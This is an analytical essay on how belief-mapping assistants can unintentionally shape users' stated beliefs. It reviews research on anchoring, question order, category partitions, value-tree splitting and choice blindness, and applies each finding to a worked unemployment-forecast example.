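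A number can influence people's estimate of something for a while after they have compared the two. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, participants compared each of thirteen objects with a random number, then estimated the objects' attributes. Each estimate leaned towards the number paired with that object, even though twelve other questions came in between. The number they had considered immediately before the estimate made little difference. In a long interview, a figure from the first few minutes could therefore still affect an answer near the end.

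This suggests that designers of a belief map should worry about the thresholds in its questions, and much less about a page number in the corner of the screen. A credence slider that starts at 0.8 falls between the two, because the user has to keep or change the number but hasn't been asked to consider whether it is right.

Warning people about anchoring doesn't seem to reduce it. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists two attempts to replicate a finding that forewarning helps people adjust further from their own starting points, and neither supported it. An assistant also can't easily identify the users who need protection. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues drew on more than 50,000 anchored estimates and concluded that existing measures can't be used to reliably identify who is more susceptible.

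### Two questions about a census

The statistician Anthony O'Hagan trains people to elicit probabilities from experts, and he has used his courses to test how the order of two questions affects the answers. In the test reported in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019), he told participants that 52.0 million people in England and Wales had stated their religion in the 2011 census. Of these, 33.2 million were Christian, and the other 18.8 million were Muslim, Hindu, Jewish, Sikh, Buddhist, of another religion or of none. He then asked for the probability that there were more than 8 million Muslims and the probability that there were more than 2 million.

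Half the participants, chosen at random within each course, got the question about 8 million first, and the rest got the one about 2 million first. Participants answered the first question before seeing the second and could not go back. About 90 people took each version, across ten courses over four years.

Those who started with 8 million gave higher average probabilities both that there were more than 8 million Muslims and that there were more than 2 million. The same pattern appeared in every course, except that one of the two averages went the other way in one course. As O'Hagan points out, the participants weren't a random sample of any population. But some courses were mostly British and others Nordic or Italian, and it would be odd for chance to produce such a consistent result.

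A coherence check would not catch the effect of question order. Suppose one person assigns a probability of 0.3 to "more than 8 million" and 0.8 to "more than 2 million", and another assigns 0.1 and 0.6. Both sets of answers are coherent because the larger number gets the smaller probability. If the two people's answers differ only because they were asked the questions in a different order, an assistant that looks for contradictions will still approve both maps.

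The participants may have been reasoning sensibly if they took the numbers as hints. Someone who had seen only "8 million" had a different hint from someone who had already seen "2 million", and the same goes for the other question. A participant might have thought that a lecturer wouldn't ask about 8 million unless it was a serious possibility. But the lecturer chose the numbers for an experiment, so the hint was worthless.

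The woman with the unemployment forecast is in a similar position. Her statement B is about unemployment above 15 per cent, and if the assistant chose that threshold, she may take it as a sign that the figure is realistic. She might have given B a higher credence if the assistant had first asked about 30 per cent, and a lower one if it had first asked about 6 per cent.

In another of O'Hagan's exercises, the wording made little difference. Participants imagined driving a customer to Heathrow airport, a journey that takes 33 minutes in usual traffic according to Google Maps. One group first gave a time they were 95 per cent sure they wouldn't exceed, and the other a time they were "almost sure" they wouldn't exceed. Both groups said about 90 minutes on average. Each group then got the other question and adjusted its first answer up or down. This was one small sample, but it suggests that people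 asked for an upper limit think of a time that feels safe, and that "95 per cent" on a belief map may mean no more than "very likely".

### From single numbers to whole distributions

A probability distribution shows how likely a person thinks each possible value is, so it records her uncertainty as well as her best guess. Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024), in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, tested whether anchors affect that uncertainty too. They asked 732 Americans about the price of a double room in a four-star hotel in central Rome on a particular Saturday in 2023. Some first had to say whether the average price was lower or higher than $134, and others did the same for $546. These were the lowest and highest real prices that day, but the participants didn't know that.

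One set of participants then gave a single number for the average price. Their estimates averaged $292 after the low anchor and $481 after the high one, a gap of $189. Another set drew a histogram of prices by clicking and dragging bars. The averages of their histograms were $339 and $418, so drawing a whole distribution cut the gap by 58 per cent, to about $80.

Holm and colleagues suggest that drawing a distribution takes more thought, or that a single number has less influence on a histogram because the two are less alike. An assistant could therefore ask the woman to sketch her expectations for the unemployment rate and read off the probability that it will exceed 15 per cent, without ever mentioning that figure. The choice of bars would also affect her answer, because people's probabilities depend on the categories they are given.

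Anchors also changed the shape of the histograms. The distributions people drew had an average standard deviation of $151 with no anchor, $141 after the low anchor and $134 after the high one. Their beliefs became narrower although they had learned nothing about hotels in Rome, so a map would show them as more certain than they had grounds to be. The evidence for narrowing after the low anchor is weaker, because the effect disappears when the spread is measured relative to the mean, the measure Holm and colleagues had planned to use. The high anchor also removed most of the long tail of expensive rooms that people otherwise drew.

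The true average was $279.50, and people without an anchor estimated it at $363. The low anchor therefore brought people closer to the truth, but only by luck, and they had no way of knowing that it had.

### Does a best guess narrow the range?

Interviewers often ask for a best guess and then for a range around it. If people anchor on their own guess, the range should be too narrow, and O'Hagan suggests this as one reason people are overconfident. Some experiments support him. But in *Does anchoring cause overconfidence only in experts?* (Bruza, Welsh and colleagues, 2011), asking for a best guess first made the ranges wider.

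The 307 participants, all psychology students, answered trivia questions about Australian football and general knowledge. They gave ranges that they were 80 per cent confident contained the right answer, and in half of the conditions they gave a best guess first. With a best guess first, the typical range grew from 11 to about 18 per cent of the true value among students who knew little about football, and from 4 to 7 per cent among those who rated themselves better than half the population.

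Bruza and colleagues think round numbers may be the reason. Someone who thinks in hundreds might give a range of 100 to 200. If she first has to name a best guess and says 100, she has already used that number, so she moves the lower end down to 0. Experts use finer numbers and have less need to do this. However, the evidence that novices reacted more strongly is shaky, because the standard test found no difference, and only a test the researchers built for the purpose found one.

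They list one earlier study in which a best guess narrowed the range and several in which the guess widened it. The widening doesn't contradict Holm's result, since a stranger's number may not affect people in the same way as their own guess. But we can't assume that asking for the range first will make users report their uncertainty more honestly.

### A starting point that changed the ranking

Starting figures can also affect the values on a belief map. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, studied a standard method from decision analysis, the field that helps people choose between options by breaking their preferences into parts. Each option gets a score on every attribute, and the scores are added up according to the attributes' importance:

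v(option) = w₁ · v₁ + w₂ · v₂

The options in the experiment were apartments that differed in monthly rent (€700 to €1,500) and distance from work (5 to 20 km). Each v runs from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best, and the weights w add up to 1.

An analyst can use the **midvalue procedure** to find out how a person's score changes with rent. A rent of €1,500 scores 0 and a rent of €700 scores 1. The analyst proposes a rent in between, say €1,340, and asks the person whether a drop from €1,500 to €1,340 would be worth as much to her as a drop from €1,340 to €700. If not, the analyst proposes other rents until she finds the two drops equally attractive. That rent is the midvalue and scores 0.5. The analyst then splits each half the same way to find the rents that score 0.25 and 0.75. Finally, the analyst checks that the points are consistent and draws a curve through them.

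The analyst has to start with some figure, and Sun and colleagues varied it. They assigned 320 people at random to five groups:

- The **low** group considered €860 and then €1,020.
- The **high** group considered €1,340 and then €1,180.
- Two **counter-anchor** groups considered both €860 and €1,340, in one order or the other.
- The **no-anchor** group got no figure at all.

Everyone then named their own midvalue. The procedure was the same for distance. The first two columns of results below show the midvalues on a scale from 0 (the bottom of the range) to 1 (the top).

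| Starting figures | Rent midvalue | Distance midvalue | Value of third apartment | People for whom it came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 37 of 73 |
| None | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 37 of 60 |
| Low, then high | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 36 of 58 |
| High, then low | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 42 of 61 |
| High | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 56 of 68 |

The rent midvalue differed by 0.07 between the low and high groups, or about €56 if the range runs from €700 to €1,500. That is 0.59 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The effect for distance was 0.42 standard deviations, and a test across all five groups fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

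The last two columns show how this affected people's choices. Before the procedure began, each participant had adjusted three apartments until she liked them equally. Two were best on one attribute and worst on the other, so with equal weights each was worth 0.5. The third was in the middle on both, and because she liked it as much as the others, it should also have been worth 0.5. When Sun and colleagues calculated its value from the participants' own curves, it ranked above the other two for 51 per cent of the low group and 82 per cent of the high group, and below them for 33 per cent and 13 per cent respectively.

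The design makes the ranking unusually fragile, since any small change breaks a three-way tie, while a clear favourite would have stayed first. Sun and colleagues reply that the leading options in real decisions often have similar scores. The third apartment also averaged above 0.5 in every group, including the one without anchors, so something in the procedure other than the anchors must favour it. The comparison between groups still holds, because this affected all of them.

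The procedure's built-in check didn't help because it tests whether a person's points are consistent with each other, and the points of someone who started too high can be perfectly consistent.

Leaving out the starting figure, or giving both a low and a high one, generally produced less extreme results than the high group's. Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between these remedies, but with only about 60 people in each group, they could easily have missed a modest one. The no-anchor group also finished very close to the low group. The low anchors may have had little effect because they happened to be close to what people would have said anyway. On the full ranges, people without an anchor put their midvalues at about €1,044 and 11 km, and the last figures the low group saw were €1,020 and 11 km.

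An empty box seems better for most questions on a belief map, partly because it is quicker. But the procedure is hard without guidance. Sun and colleagues had to exclude 84 people who gave impossible or identical answers. A user who can't answer may need an example, and two examples, one at each end of the range, would be safer than one.

### When the number comes from an AI

An AI's estimate, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, may be informative, so users who move towards it may simply be learning from it.

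Researchers often measure such movement with the weight of advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's number − first answer)

A weight of 0 means the user kept her answer, and 1 means she adopted the AI's. If she first gives 0.8, the assistant gives 0.4 and she settles on 0.6, the weight is 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), people estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate shown. The average weight was 0.51. People moved towards the AI's number whether this made their estimate better or worse.

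That sounds damning, but half may be about right. Suppose that neither the person nor the AI tends to err in one particular direction, and that their errors are unrelated. The weight on the AI's number that makes the final answer most accurate is then

best weight = E² / (E² + A²)

where E is the typical size of the person's errors and A the typical size of the AI's. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If her errors are usually twice as large as the AI's, it is 0.8, and if they are half as large, it is 0.2. Nor can she be expected to move only when the AI is right, because she doesn't know the answer. She can be expected to give less weight to suggestions that look wrong on inspection, and to an assistant with a poor record on the subject.

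The errors on a belief map are often related. If the assistant bases its unemployment forecast on the same newspaper articles the woman has read, it may repeat her mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

A simple way to tell learning from steering is to ask whether the assistant's number would have been different if the facts had been. A forecast based on labour statistics passes this test to the extent that the assistant uses them well. A placeholder in a form fails it, as does the analyst's €1,340, because that figure was no evidence of how much anyone minded paying rent.

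Even a good number can sway people's estimates depending on when they see it. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw a number either before or after some background information and then gave an estimate. The numbers were deliberately too high or too low, and didn't come from an AI. People who saw the number first gave estimates about halfway between it and the true value, while those who read the background first got about two thirds of the way to the true value. Both groups had the same information when they answered, so the difference came from the order alone. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the paper states 0.52 standard deviations but its averages imply nearly 0.8.

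Two other experiments show how to separate these influences when the advice does come from an AI. In *First Impressions* (2026), shoppers see an AI summary of a product either before or after other users' reviews. Everyone sees both, so the design can show whether the one they see first has more influence on their final opinion. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people judge from a photograph how likely it is that someone is over 21. They answer on a slider with no starting value, then see an AI's recommendation and may revise their answer, with a reminder that they don't have to.

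Asking for the user's view first is appealing for a belief map because it preserves what the user thought before the assistant gave its opinion. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes the same for accountants, who would record an estimate, their main evidence and their confidence before seeing the AI's answer. The proposal leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the AI or make people stick to their own mistakes. Users can also anchor on their own answers, so someone who has just entered 0.8 may give too little weight to a well-founded 0.4 from the assistant.

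## How the choice of categories and links shapes the map

Even if a user gives her own number before she sees the assistant's, she is still answering the assistant's question. Someone has already decided that unemployment belongs on her map, that 15 per cent is a level worth asking about, and that unemployment depends on office automation rather than, say, interest rates. These decisions can determine much of her conclusion before she gives a number. If a map lists four ways in which AI could destroy jobs and puts everything else under "other", those four will probably get most of the probability.

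### Causes that drop off the list

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they had published two years earlier about why cars fail to start. They gave students a diagram with six main causes, each with more detailed causes beneath it, and a seventh branch for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each branch. Other students saw a diagram with three of the six causes missing. The instructions warned everyone that the main causes probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

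| Cause | Full diagram (93 students) | Shortened diagram (29 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | missing |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | missing |
| Mischief | 5.1 | missing |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 |

Students with the full diagram attributed 39 of every 100 failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Students with the shortened diagram, which left out those three branches, attributed 14 to "all other problems" and the rest to the three causes still shown. If they had moved all 39 to "all other problems", that branch would have reached about 47. A different shortened diagram, without the battery, fuel and engine branches, gave a similar result. Students attributed 23 failures to "all other problems", compared with the 61 expected if they had moved all the failures from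 the missing branches there.

Professional mechanics made the same mistake. Their figure for "all other problems" rose from 6 to about 22, when it should have reached 44. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as laypeople, which seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 40 per cent of the missing probability into that category and the students only 16 per cent. The two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics, though, so the size of their advantage over the students is uncertain.

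Another study found that people given a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. So a map that leaves out some causes of unemployment could make the remaining causes look more important and unemployment look less likely.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability). People may be unsure where one category ends, and count a broken starter motor as a battery problem (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important (credibility). That trust could be reasonable if an expert chose the causes, but misplaced if an assistant listed only three to fit the screen.

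The experiment shows that the two diagrams produced figures that can't both be right, and that the difference came from what each diagram included. The figures from the full diagram could still be wrong.

### Splitting a category in two

In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan reports an exercise in which he gave people on one of his courses a table of China's medals at all previous Summer Olympics and asked how many it would win at the next. One version of the question had eight categories, from "more than 119" down to "less than 60". The other split the last category into "between 50 and 59" and "less than 50". On average, people gave "less than 60" a probability of 0.077 as a single category and a total of 0.104 when it was split. Forgotten causes can't explain this difference, but O'Hagan warns that the sample was small and the result proves little by itself.

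This is an example of partition dependence, the tendency of probabilities to change with the categories into which someone divides the possibilities. O'Hagan's explanation is that people tend to spread probability evenly over the categories, and their answers are a compromise between that even spread and what they believe. We can write this as

stated probability = λ × (even share) + (1 − λ) × (own belief)

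where λ, between 0 and 1, is the pull of the even spread. In the medals exercise, the even share for fewer than 60 medals is 1/8, or 0.125, with eight categories, and 2/9, or 0.222, with nine.

Suppose the woman with the unemployment forecast privately thinks there is a 0.2 chance of a rate above 15 per cent, and that λ is 0.25. Her answer then depends on the categories the assistant offers:

| Categories for the unemployment rate (per cent) | Even share above 15 | Her answer |
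|---|---|---|
| Below 5; 5–10; 10–15; above 15 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Below 15; above 15 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Below 10; 10–15; 15–20; 20–25; above 25 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Asking whether the rate will exceed 15 per cent has the same problem, because a yes-or-no question has two categories and pulls her towards 0.5. If she had no view before the assistant asked, λ may be close to 1, in which case the categories more or less determine her answer.

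*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports five studies of partition dependence, which was weaker among people who knew more about the subject but still affected top experts in decision analysis. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar pattern for causes missing from a diagram. A map of someone's whole worldview is bound to include subjects they know little about, and the categories will probably matter most for those subjects.

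### Values and the shape of the tree

Decision analysts often record a person's values as a value tree, which divides them into branches and gives each branch a share of the total weight. Splitting bias is the tendency of an item to gain weight when someone divides it into parts.

*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) attributes this to the same habit of dividing things evenly. In its model, people start with equal weights at each branch of the tree and then adjust too little towards what they really prefer. Jacobi and Hobbs use the model to estimate the bias and correct for it.

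Suppose the woman says that policy on AI should promote prosperity, freedom and fairness, and each starts with a third of the weight. If the assistant replaces fairness with "fair pay", "equal chances" and "help for the poor", and leaves these beside the other two, those three together start with three fifths of the weight. If it puts them under fairness instead, fairness keeps its third and each part starts with a ninth. She may see the choice between these as a matter of layout and not think to object.

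*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* offers another explanation. People's scores may mostly reflect how they rank things, and much less how strongly they prefer one to another. The analyst then divides each score by the total. Say a person gives prosperity 100 points and fairness 80, which gives fairness 44 per cent of the weight. If the analyst splits fairness into "fair pay" and "equal chances", she may give them 80 and 70, since both still rank just below prosperity. Fairness now has 150 of the 250 points, or 60 per cent.

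The effect of splitting on any one person is harder to determine. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) argue that averages over large groups can't establish a bias in individuals, partly because averages tend towards even weights anyway. If half of a group gives prosperity 0.9 and fairness 0.1, and the other half does the reverse, the average is 0.5 for each, though nobody divided the weight evenly. An assistant that corrected every user's weights by the average bias would therefore make some maps worse.

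The result of a comparison can also depend on which attribute the analyst chooses to adjust. In the even swaps method, a person changes one option until it matches the other on some attribute, then compensates by changing a second attribute. She can then ignore the attribute on which the options match. For example, she might be choosing between a €900 apartment 15 km from work and a €1,200 apartment 5 km from work. An analyst asks how much more she would pay for the cheaper apartment if it were 5 km away. She says €250, which brings it to €1,150, so it beats the €1,200 apartment. But the analyst could have asked how much farther from work she would accept the more expensive apartment being if it cost €900. If she says 8 km, it is now 13 km away and beats the apartment 15 km away.

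If a kilometre were worth €30 to her throughout, she would have said €300 and 10 km, and the apartments would have tied. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen reported in 2016 that different sequences of swaps systematically led people to different choices. They attributed this to loss aversion and to a tendency to give extra weight to the attribute in which people state their answer. Either bias would make the woman's two answers too small. An assistant that helps a user weigh freedom against safety one trade at a time would also have to choose a sequence of swaps.

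### Which statements have links

A missing link can also affect the conclusion. In a Bayesian network, if no path of arrows connects two statements, the program treats them as independent, so learning that one is true doesn't change the probability of the other. On a less formal map, a missing link may only mean that nobody asked whether the statements are related. The user can't tell by looking whether a missing link means the statements are independent or that nobody considered the question.

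The woman's forecasts conflicted only because the assistant had asked about the link between office automation and unemployment. Suppose she also believes shorter working weeks would spread the remaining work among more people, but the assistant never connects this to unemployment. If the assistant explores only links that make unemployment more likely, the contradictions it finds will mostly be reasons to raise her unemployment forecast.

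Links can also cause a program to count the same reason twice. "AI will do most office work" and "companies will need far fewer clerks" are nearly the same claim. Suppose a program starts from a credence of 0.3 in high unemployment and treats each supporting statement as separate evidence that triples the odds. With one of the two statements on the map, the credence rises to 0.56, and with both it rises to 0.79. The second statement raises the credence even though the user has learned nothing more about unemployment, because the assistant has entered her reason twice.

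### How well language models recover beliefs from text

Work by Papakonstantinou and colleagues gives some idea of how accurately a model can do this job. They used 3,082 posts by 346 people on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to challenge. Their method extracts statements of belief, keeping the writer's words as far as possible. It then rates, from 1 to 7, how far each post agrees with a broader belief from a Pew Research Center survey.

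On a test set of 200 posts, the specially trained version of GPT-4o came within one point of the human ratings 82 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for human annotators. The ordinary version scored 53 per cent, not far above the roughly 39 per cent that random guessing would get if the true ratings were spread evenly over the scale. The trained model's accuracy fell to 73 per cent for people whose posts were not in its training data. A rating within one point can still mistake a neutral 4 for a mildly favourable 5.

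Those figures are about single beliefs. To test the links between them, Papakonstantinou and colleagues calculated how beliefs correlated among the forum's users and compared the results with a survey of Americans. The two sets of correlations correlated at 0.56, which they call moderate agreement. Some disagreement is expected because the forum's users are disproportionately young, white, middle-class American men.

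But even perfect agreement with the survey would not show that the method can map one person's beliefs, because correlations of this kind describe a group. People who think corporate profits are too high may also tend to think the economic system favours the powerful, but a particular user may hold only one of these views. Or she may hold both for unrelated reasons, so linking them would misrepresent her thinking. An assistant that filled gaps in her map with the usual pattern would have the same weakness as HugAgent's pattern score, and would serve unusual thinkers worst.

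The method can also place beliefs only within the topics it starts with, which came from Pew's surveys. This makes results easy to check, but a belief that fits none of the topics can't appear. Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Benchmark for Zero-Shot Belief Inference in Large Language Models* that most computational research on beliefs has stayed within narrow social and political subjects, and that it remains unclear how well language models handle a wider range.

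### Where the default categories come from

If nobody supplies a list of categories, the model has to use its own. Stanford HAI's *When AI Imagines a Tree* (2025) describes how Nava Haghighi, a doctoral student at Stanford, asked ChatGPT for a picture of a tree. She had imagined one with roots but got only a trunk and branches. When she added that she was from Iran, she got stereotypical Iranian patterns and a desert, but still no roots. The roots appeared only when she wrote that everything in the world is connected.

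In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's values from its ontology, meaning its assumptions about what exists and what there is to talk about. They put 14 questions to four chatbots: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Copilot and Bard. When they asked what a human is, some chatbots acknowledged that cultures disagree, but every definition described a biological individual. Bard described humans as "interconnected beings" only after they prompted it to consider non-Western philosophies.

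A few pictures and four chatbots, all now old, don't show how often today's models do this, but they illustrate how a model can give a disclaimer and still use its default. A belief-mapping assistant might tell a user that people understand work in many ways, then record only paid jobs. If she thinks of caring for her parents as work, her map of the future of work will leave it out, and adjusting the unemployment figure won't fix that.

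Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, studied more recent systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They gave eight models a questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing (worth exploring) and alive (animate rather than mechanical). On average, the models scored below the human mean on all four, and they differed from one another less than people do. In a longer survey of 119 positions on subjects such as human nature, morality and knowledge, the models agreed with each other on about half.

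Training after the initial stage may explain some of the low scores. The basic version of Llama 3.1 70B, trained only to predict text, scored within the human range on good, safe and alive. The version trained further to act as an assistant scored lower on all three. However, this compares only one pair of models.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues measured the models' own answers, and a model that rates the world as dangerous won't necessarily put more dangers on a user's map. Testing that would require giving several models the same interview. But the models' answers agreed, so a user can't rely on a second assistant to expose the first one's assumptions, since the two may share them. The designer's instructions can also matter. A 171-word contemplative prompt, whose themes included mindfulness and care, moved more than half of the positions in the longer survey.

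### What people draw without a format

Boxes and arrows are a default too. Li, Deva and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Picture Paint a Thousand Words?*, asked 41 Americans to draw and write down their views without giving them any format. Each person covered two topics, either vaccination and school spending or generative AI and the safety of cycling. That produced 82 drawings. The researchers counted 28 that told a story through a scene and 31 with a facial expression, but only 8 diagrams, 6 equations and 4 charts. (A drawing could fall under several headings.)

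Asking for a picture encourages pictures, so this doesn't prove that people think in scenes. But some drawings show things that a map of boxes and arrows would easily lose. One person drew a smiling face with a frown to show mixed feelings about AI. Another drew a car and a bicycle in separate lanes to say that bicycles have little to do with accidents. On a belief map, that opinion would be a missing arrow, which looks the same as having no opinion. A third drew a teacher, money and computers adding up to a doctoral hat. An assistant might turn this into an arrow from money to achievement and leave out the teacher.

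Drawings can also leave out a person's opinion. Eleven of the 82 showed only the topic, such as a syringe, and the opinion was in the written answer. Most of the people who drew diagrams said drawing played no part in their lives, so diagrams were not only for enthusiasts.

### Which simplifications matter

Any map has to leave things out, so simplifying is not in itself a fault in an assistant. A simplification biases the user's conclusion if putting the missing piece back would change that conclusion; otherwise it only loses detail.

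Merging accountants and payroll clerks into "office workers" loses only detail if the user expects the same future for both. Rounding a credence from 0.72 to 0.7 also loses only detail, unless something depends on the exact figure. Leaving teachers out of the calculation about schools is worse, because money and computers would then appear to be enough. Dropping every reason on one side of a question is worse still, because it biases the conclusion toward the other side.

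Whether a map's categories are good enough depends on what the user wants to know. A map that treats "work" as paid employment may be fine for forecasting the unemployment rate but badly misleading for deciding how to spend the next ten years. Extra detail can also bias a conclusion. In O'Hagan's medals exercise, neither version left anything out, yet adding a distinction changed people's probabilities. A user can check for this bias by merging the categories again and seeing whether their total probability stays the same.

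Users may not notice when they need to apply the test. In the experiment on cars, removing large parts of the diagram made little difference to how complete people thought it was.

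## What a user's approval of the map shows

A designer might reply that users don't have to spot these problems unprompted, because the assistant shows them the map and asks whether it is right. In the Visual Network tool, for example, participants evaluate every statement the model extracts. If the woman with the unemployment forecast approves her map, it seems fair to call it hers. The argument goes like this:

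1. The user read the summary of her views.
2. People notice when someone misstates their views.
3. She was free to change the summary, and she approved it.
4. So the map is her own.

The first premise must often be false, since people approve all sorts of text without reading it. But designers could fix that, for instance by having the user read each statement aloud. The second premise is the bigger problem. Swedish researchers had people read their answers to a political survey aloud, and about half the time they still accepted opinions they had never given.

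### Would people notice a mistake?

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation, but on some trials used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Most of the time, people didn't notice the switch and explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. When the researchers asked afterwards whether they would notice such a switch, almost all said yes. The researchers called this effect choice blindness, and critics soon objected that nobody cares much about a choice between strangers' faces, as Strandberg (2020) recounts in *The malleability of political attitudes*.

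Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, applied the trick to politics. In the last weeks before Sweden's 2010 general election, they asked 160 people how they intended to vote and how far they agreed with 12 statements that divided the left and right coalitions, such as "Gasoline taxes should be increased". For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet that favoured the other side and stuck it over the original, changing about seven answers per person.

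Each participant then explained some of their answers, about four of which had been altered. Participants corrected only 22 per cent of the altered answers, and 47 per cent of participants corrected none. Those who made corrections said they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected the researchers.

Next, the experimenter added up the answers to show which coalition each person favoured. For 92 per cent the total now pointed to the wrong side, and all of them accepted it as their own. This total resembles a read-back summary, because it turns many answers into one claim about the person. Voting intentions also moved an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale towards the false result, compared with 2 points towards the true result among people with unaltered answers. Hall and colleagues measured this within the same session, before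 they revealed the trick, so the shift doesn't show that anyone would have voted differently.

Later experiments found very different rates of correction. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Strandberg, Hall and colleagues, 2019), 118 people corrected just over half of the altered answers. Strandberg's thesis describes two experiments during the 2016 American presidential election, in which people rated Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on leadership traits. The researchers moved many of the strongest ratings to the middle of the scale. Most participants then explained why they were open-minded, including a Trump supporter who said, "I'd like to think I'm a little moderate."

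| Experiment | What the researchers did to the answers | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish election, 2010 | Moved them to the other side | 22% |
| Swedish policy survey, 140 people | Moved them to the other side | 48% |
| Same survey, 232 people | Moved them to the other side | 50% |
| Swedish survey, 118 people | Moved them to the other side | 58% |
| American election, 136 people in person | Moved them to the middle | 12% |
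| American election, 498 people online | Moved them to the middle | 41% |

These rates vary too much for any one of them to serve as an estimate for belief maps, and they seem to depend on both the issue and the person. In the study of 118 people, only the extremity of the original answer, not political awareness or the issue's importance to the person, predicted whether someone would correct the altered answer. This is discouraging for belief maps because many credences are middling guesses, and people may be least likely to notice a mistake in those.

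### Giving reasons for someone else's answer

A user who misses a mistake might forget it by the next day. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the effect of a missed mistake lasts, using the two policy surveys listed above. Participants, whose average age was about 23, rated their agreement with 12 statements from 0 to 100 on a tablet. The tablet then moved two of their answers across the midpoint, to between 15 and 35 or between 65 and 85. Participants went over those two answers and two unchanged ones with an experimenter.

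Participants read each statement aloud, then said where the mark was and whether this meant they agreed or disagreed. They could press a button to change an answer at any time. Half, chosen at random, also had to explain why they held the view. The experimenter didn't argue with them. All participants rated the same statements again a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

Answers that people had corrected hardly changed, nor did answers the tablet had not altered. Where people had accepted an altered answer, their views moved by nearly a quarter of the scale within minutes. A week later, the shift was still about 10 points among people who had only acknowledged the false answer and about 20 among those who had given reasons for it. By then, 41 per cent of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47 per cent in the second were on the opposite side from the person's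 original view, compared with 12 and 17 per cent of unaltered answers.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect, because people were more likely to accept a false answer if they had been unsure of the original. A fairer comparison counts all the altered answers, whether or not people corrected them, because the tablet picked them at random. By that measure, the shift was 12 to 13 points within minutes. After a week, it was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. These later shifts are much smaller, but people had seen the false answer only once and had since gone back to their ordinary lives.

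The finding about reasons needs the same caution. Across all altered answers, asking for reasons added only about 3 points to the initial shift in each experiment, which could be chance. The request may have had two opposite effects. People who had to explain their answers corrected about 10 percentage points more of the altered ones in both experiments, though this difference could also be chance. Those who still missed the alteration may have become more convinced of the altered answer by explaining it.

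It would be natural to conclude that these people had no real opinions. But their unaltered answers stayed put for a week, so they weren't making up new ones each time. Strandberg and colleagues think they were behaving fairly sensibly. Someone who wants to know what she thinks can consult her memory and also the written record of what she said earlier. If she gives the record a weight w, then

new answer = w × recorded answer + (1 − w) × remembered answer

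Suppose the woman gave high unemployment a probability of 0.3 and her map falsely shows 0.7. With w at 0.5, she would now say 0.5, halfway to the map's figure, which is roughly how far the participants moved at first. Trusting the record is reasonable if records are usually right, but this one gives her no evidence about unemployment and misleads her about what she believed.

An assistant could do more damage if it makes this mistake and then asks her why she expects high unemployment. She may well object, but if she doesn't, she will probably come up with reasons, as people in these experiments did. Strandberg's thesis describes a woman who had strongly agreed that Sweden should bring back a tax on the rich. When her answer was shown as 15 per cent, she explained that "just because you earn more money you shouldn't get punished for that". A belief-mapping assistant would add a reason like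 this to the map as support for the wrong number. The provenance record would correctly list the user as the source. Unless the record also included the question that prompted her, nobody checking the map later could see that she was defending a mistake.

Correcting a false answer may not undo all of its effect. In the second experiment, the longer people spent on a false answer before correcting it, the further their later answers shifted towards it. Strandberg and colleagues suspect that some people began arguing for the false answer before correcting it.

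### How much approval is worth

Approval is still some evidence that a map is accurate. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 statements right, and the user approves all 80. If she catches half of the 20 mistakes, she approves 90 statements, and 89 per cent of them are right. If she catches only 22 per cent of the mistakes, the figure is about 84 per cent. Both figures are above the assistant's 80 per cent, but not by much. A designer learns more from her objections, because in this example she objects only to mistakes.

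Users of a belief map might do better than the people in these experiments, who thought they were looking at marks they had just made and so blamed themselves when something seemed wrong. A user knows that software wrote her summary and can blame the software. But an assistant's mistakes may be harder to notice than a reversed answer, such as writing "most jobs" where she meant "most tasks".

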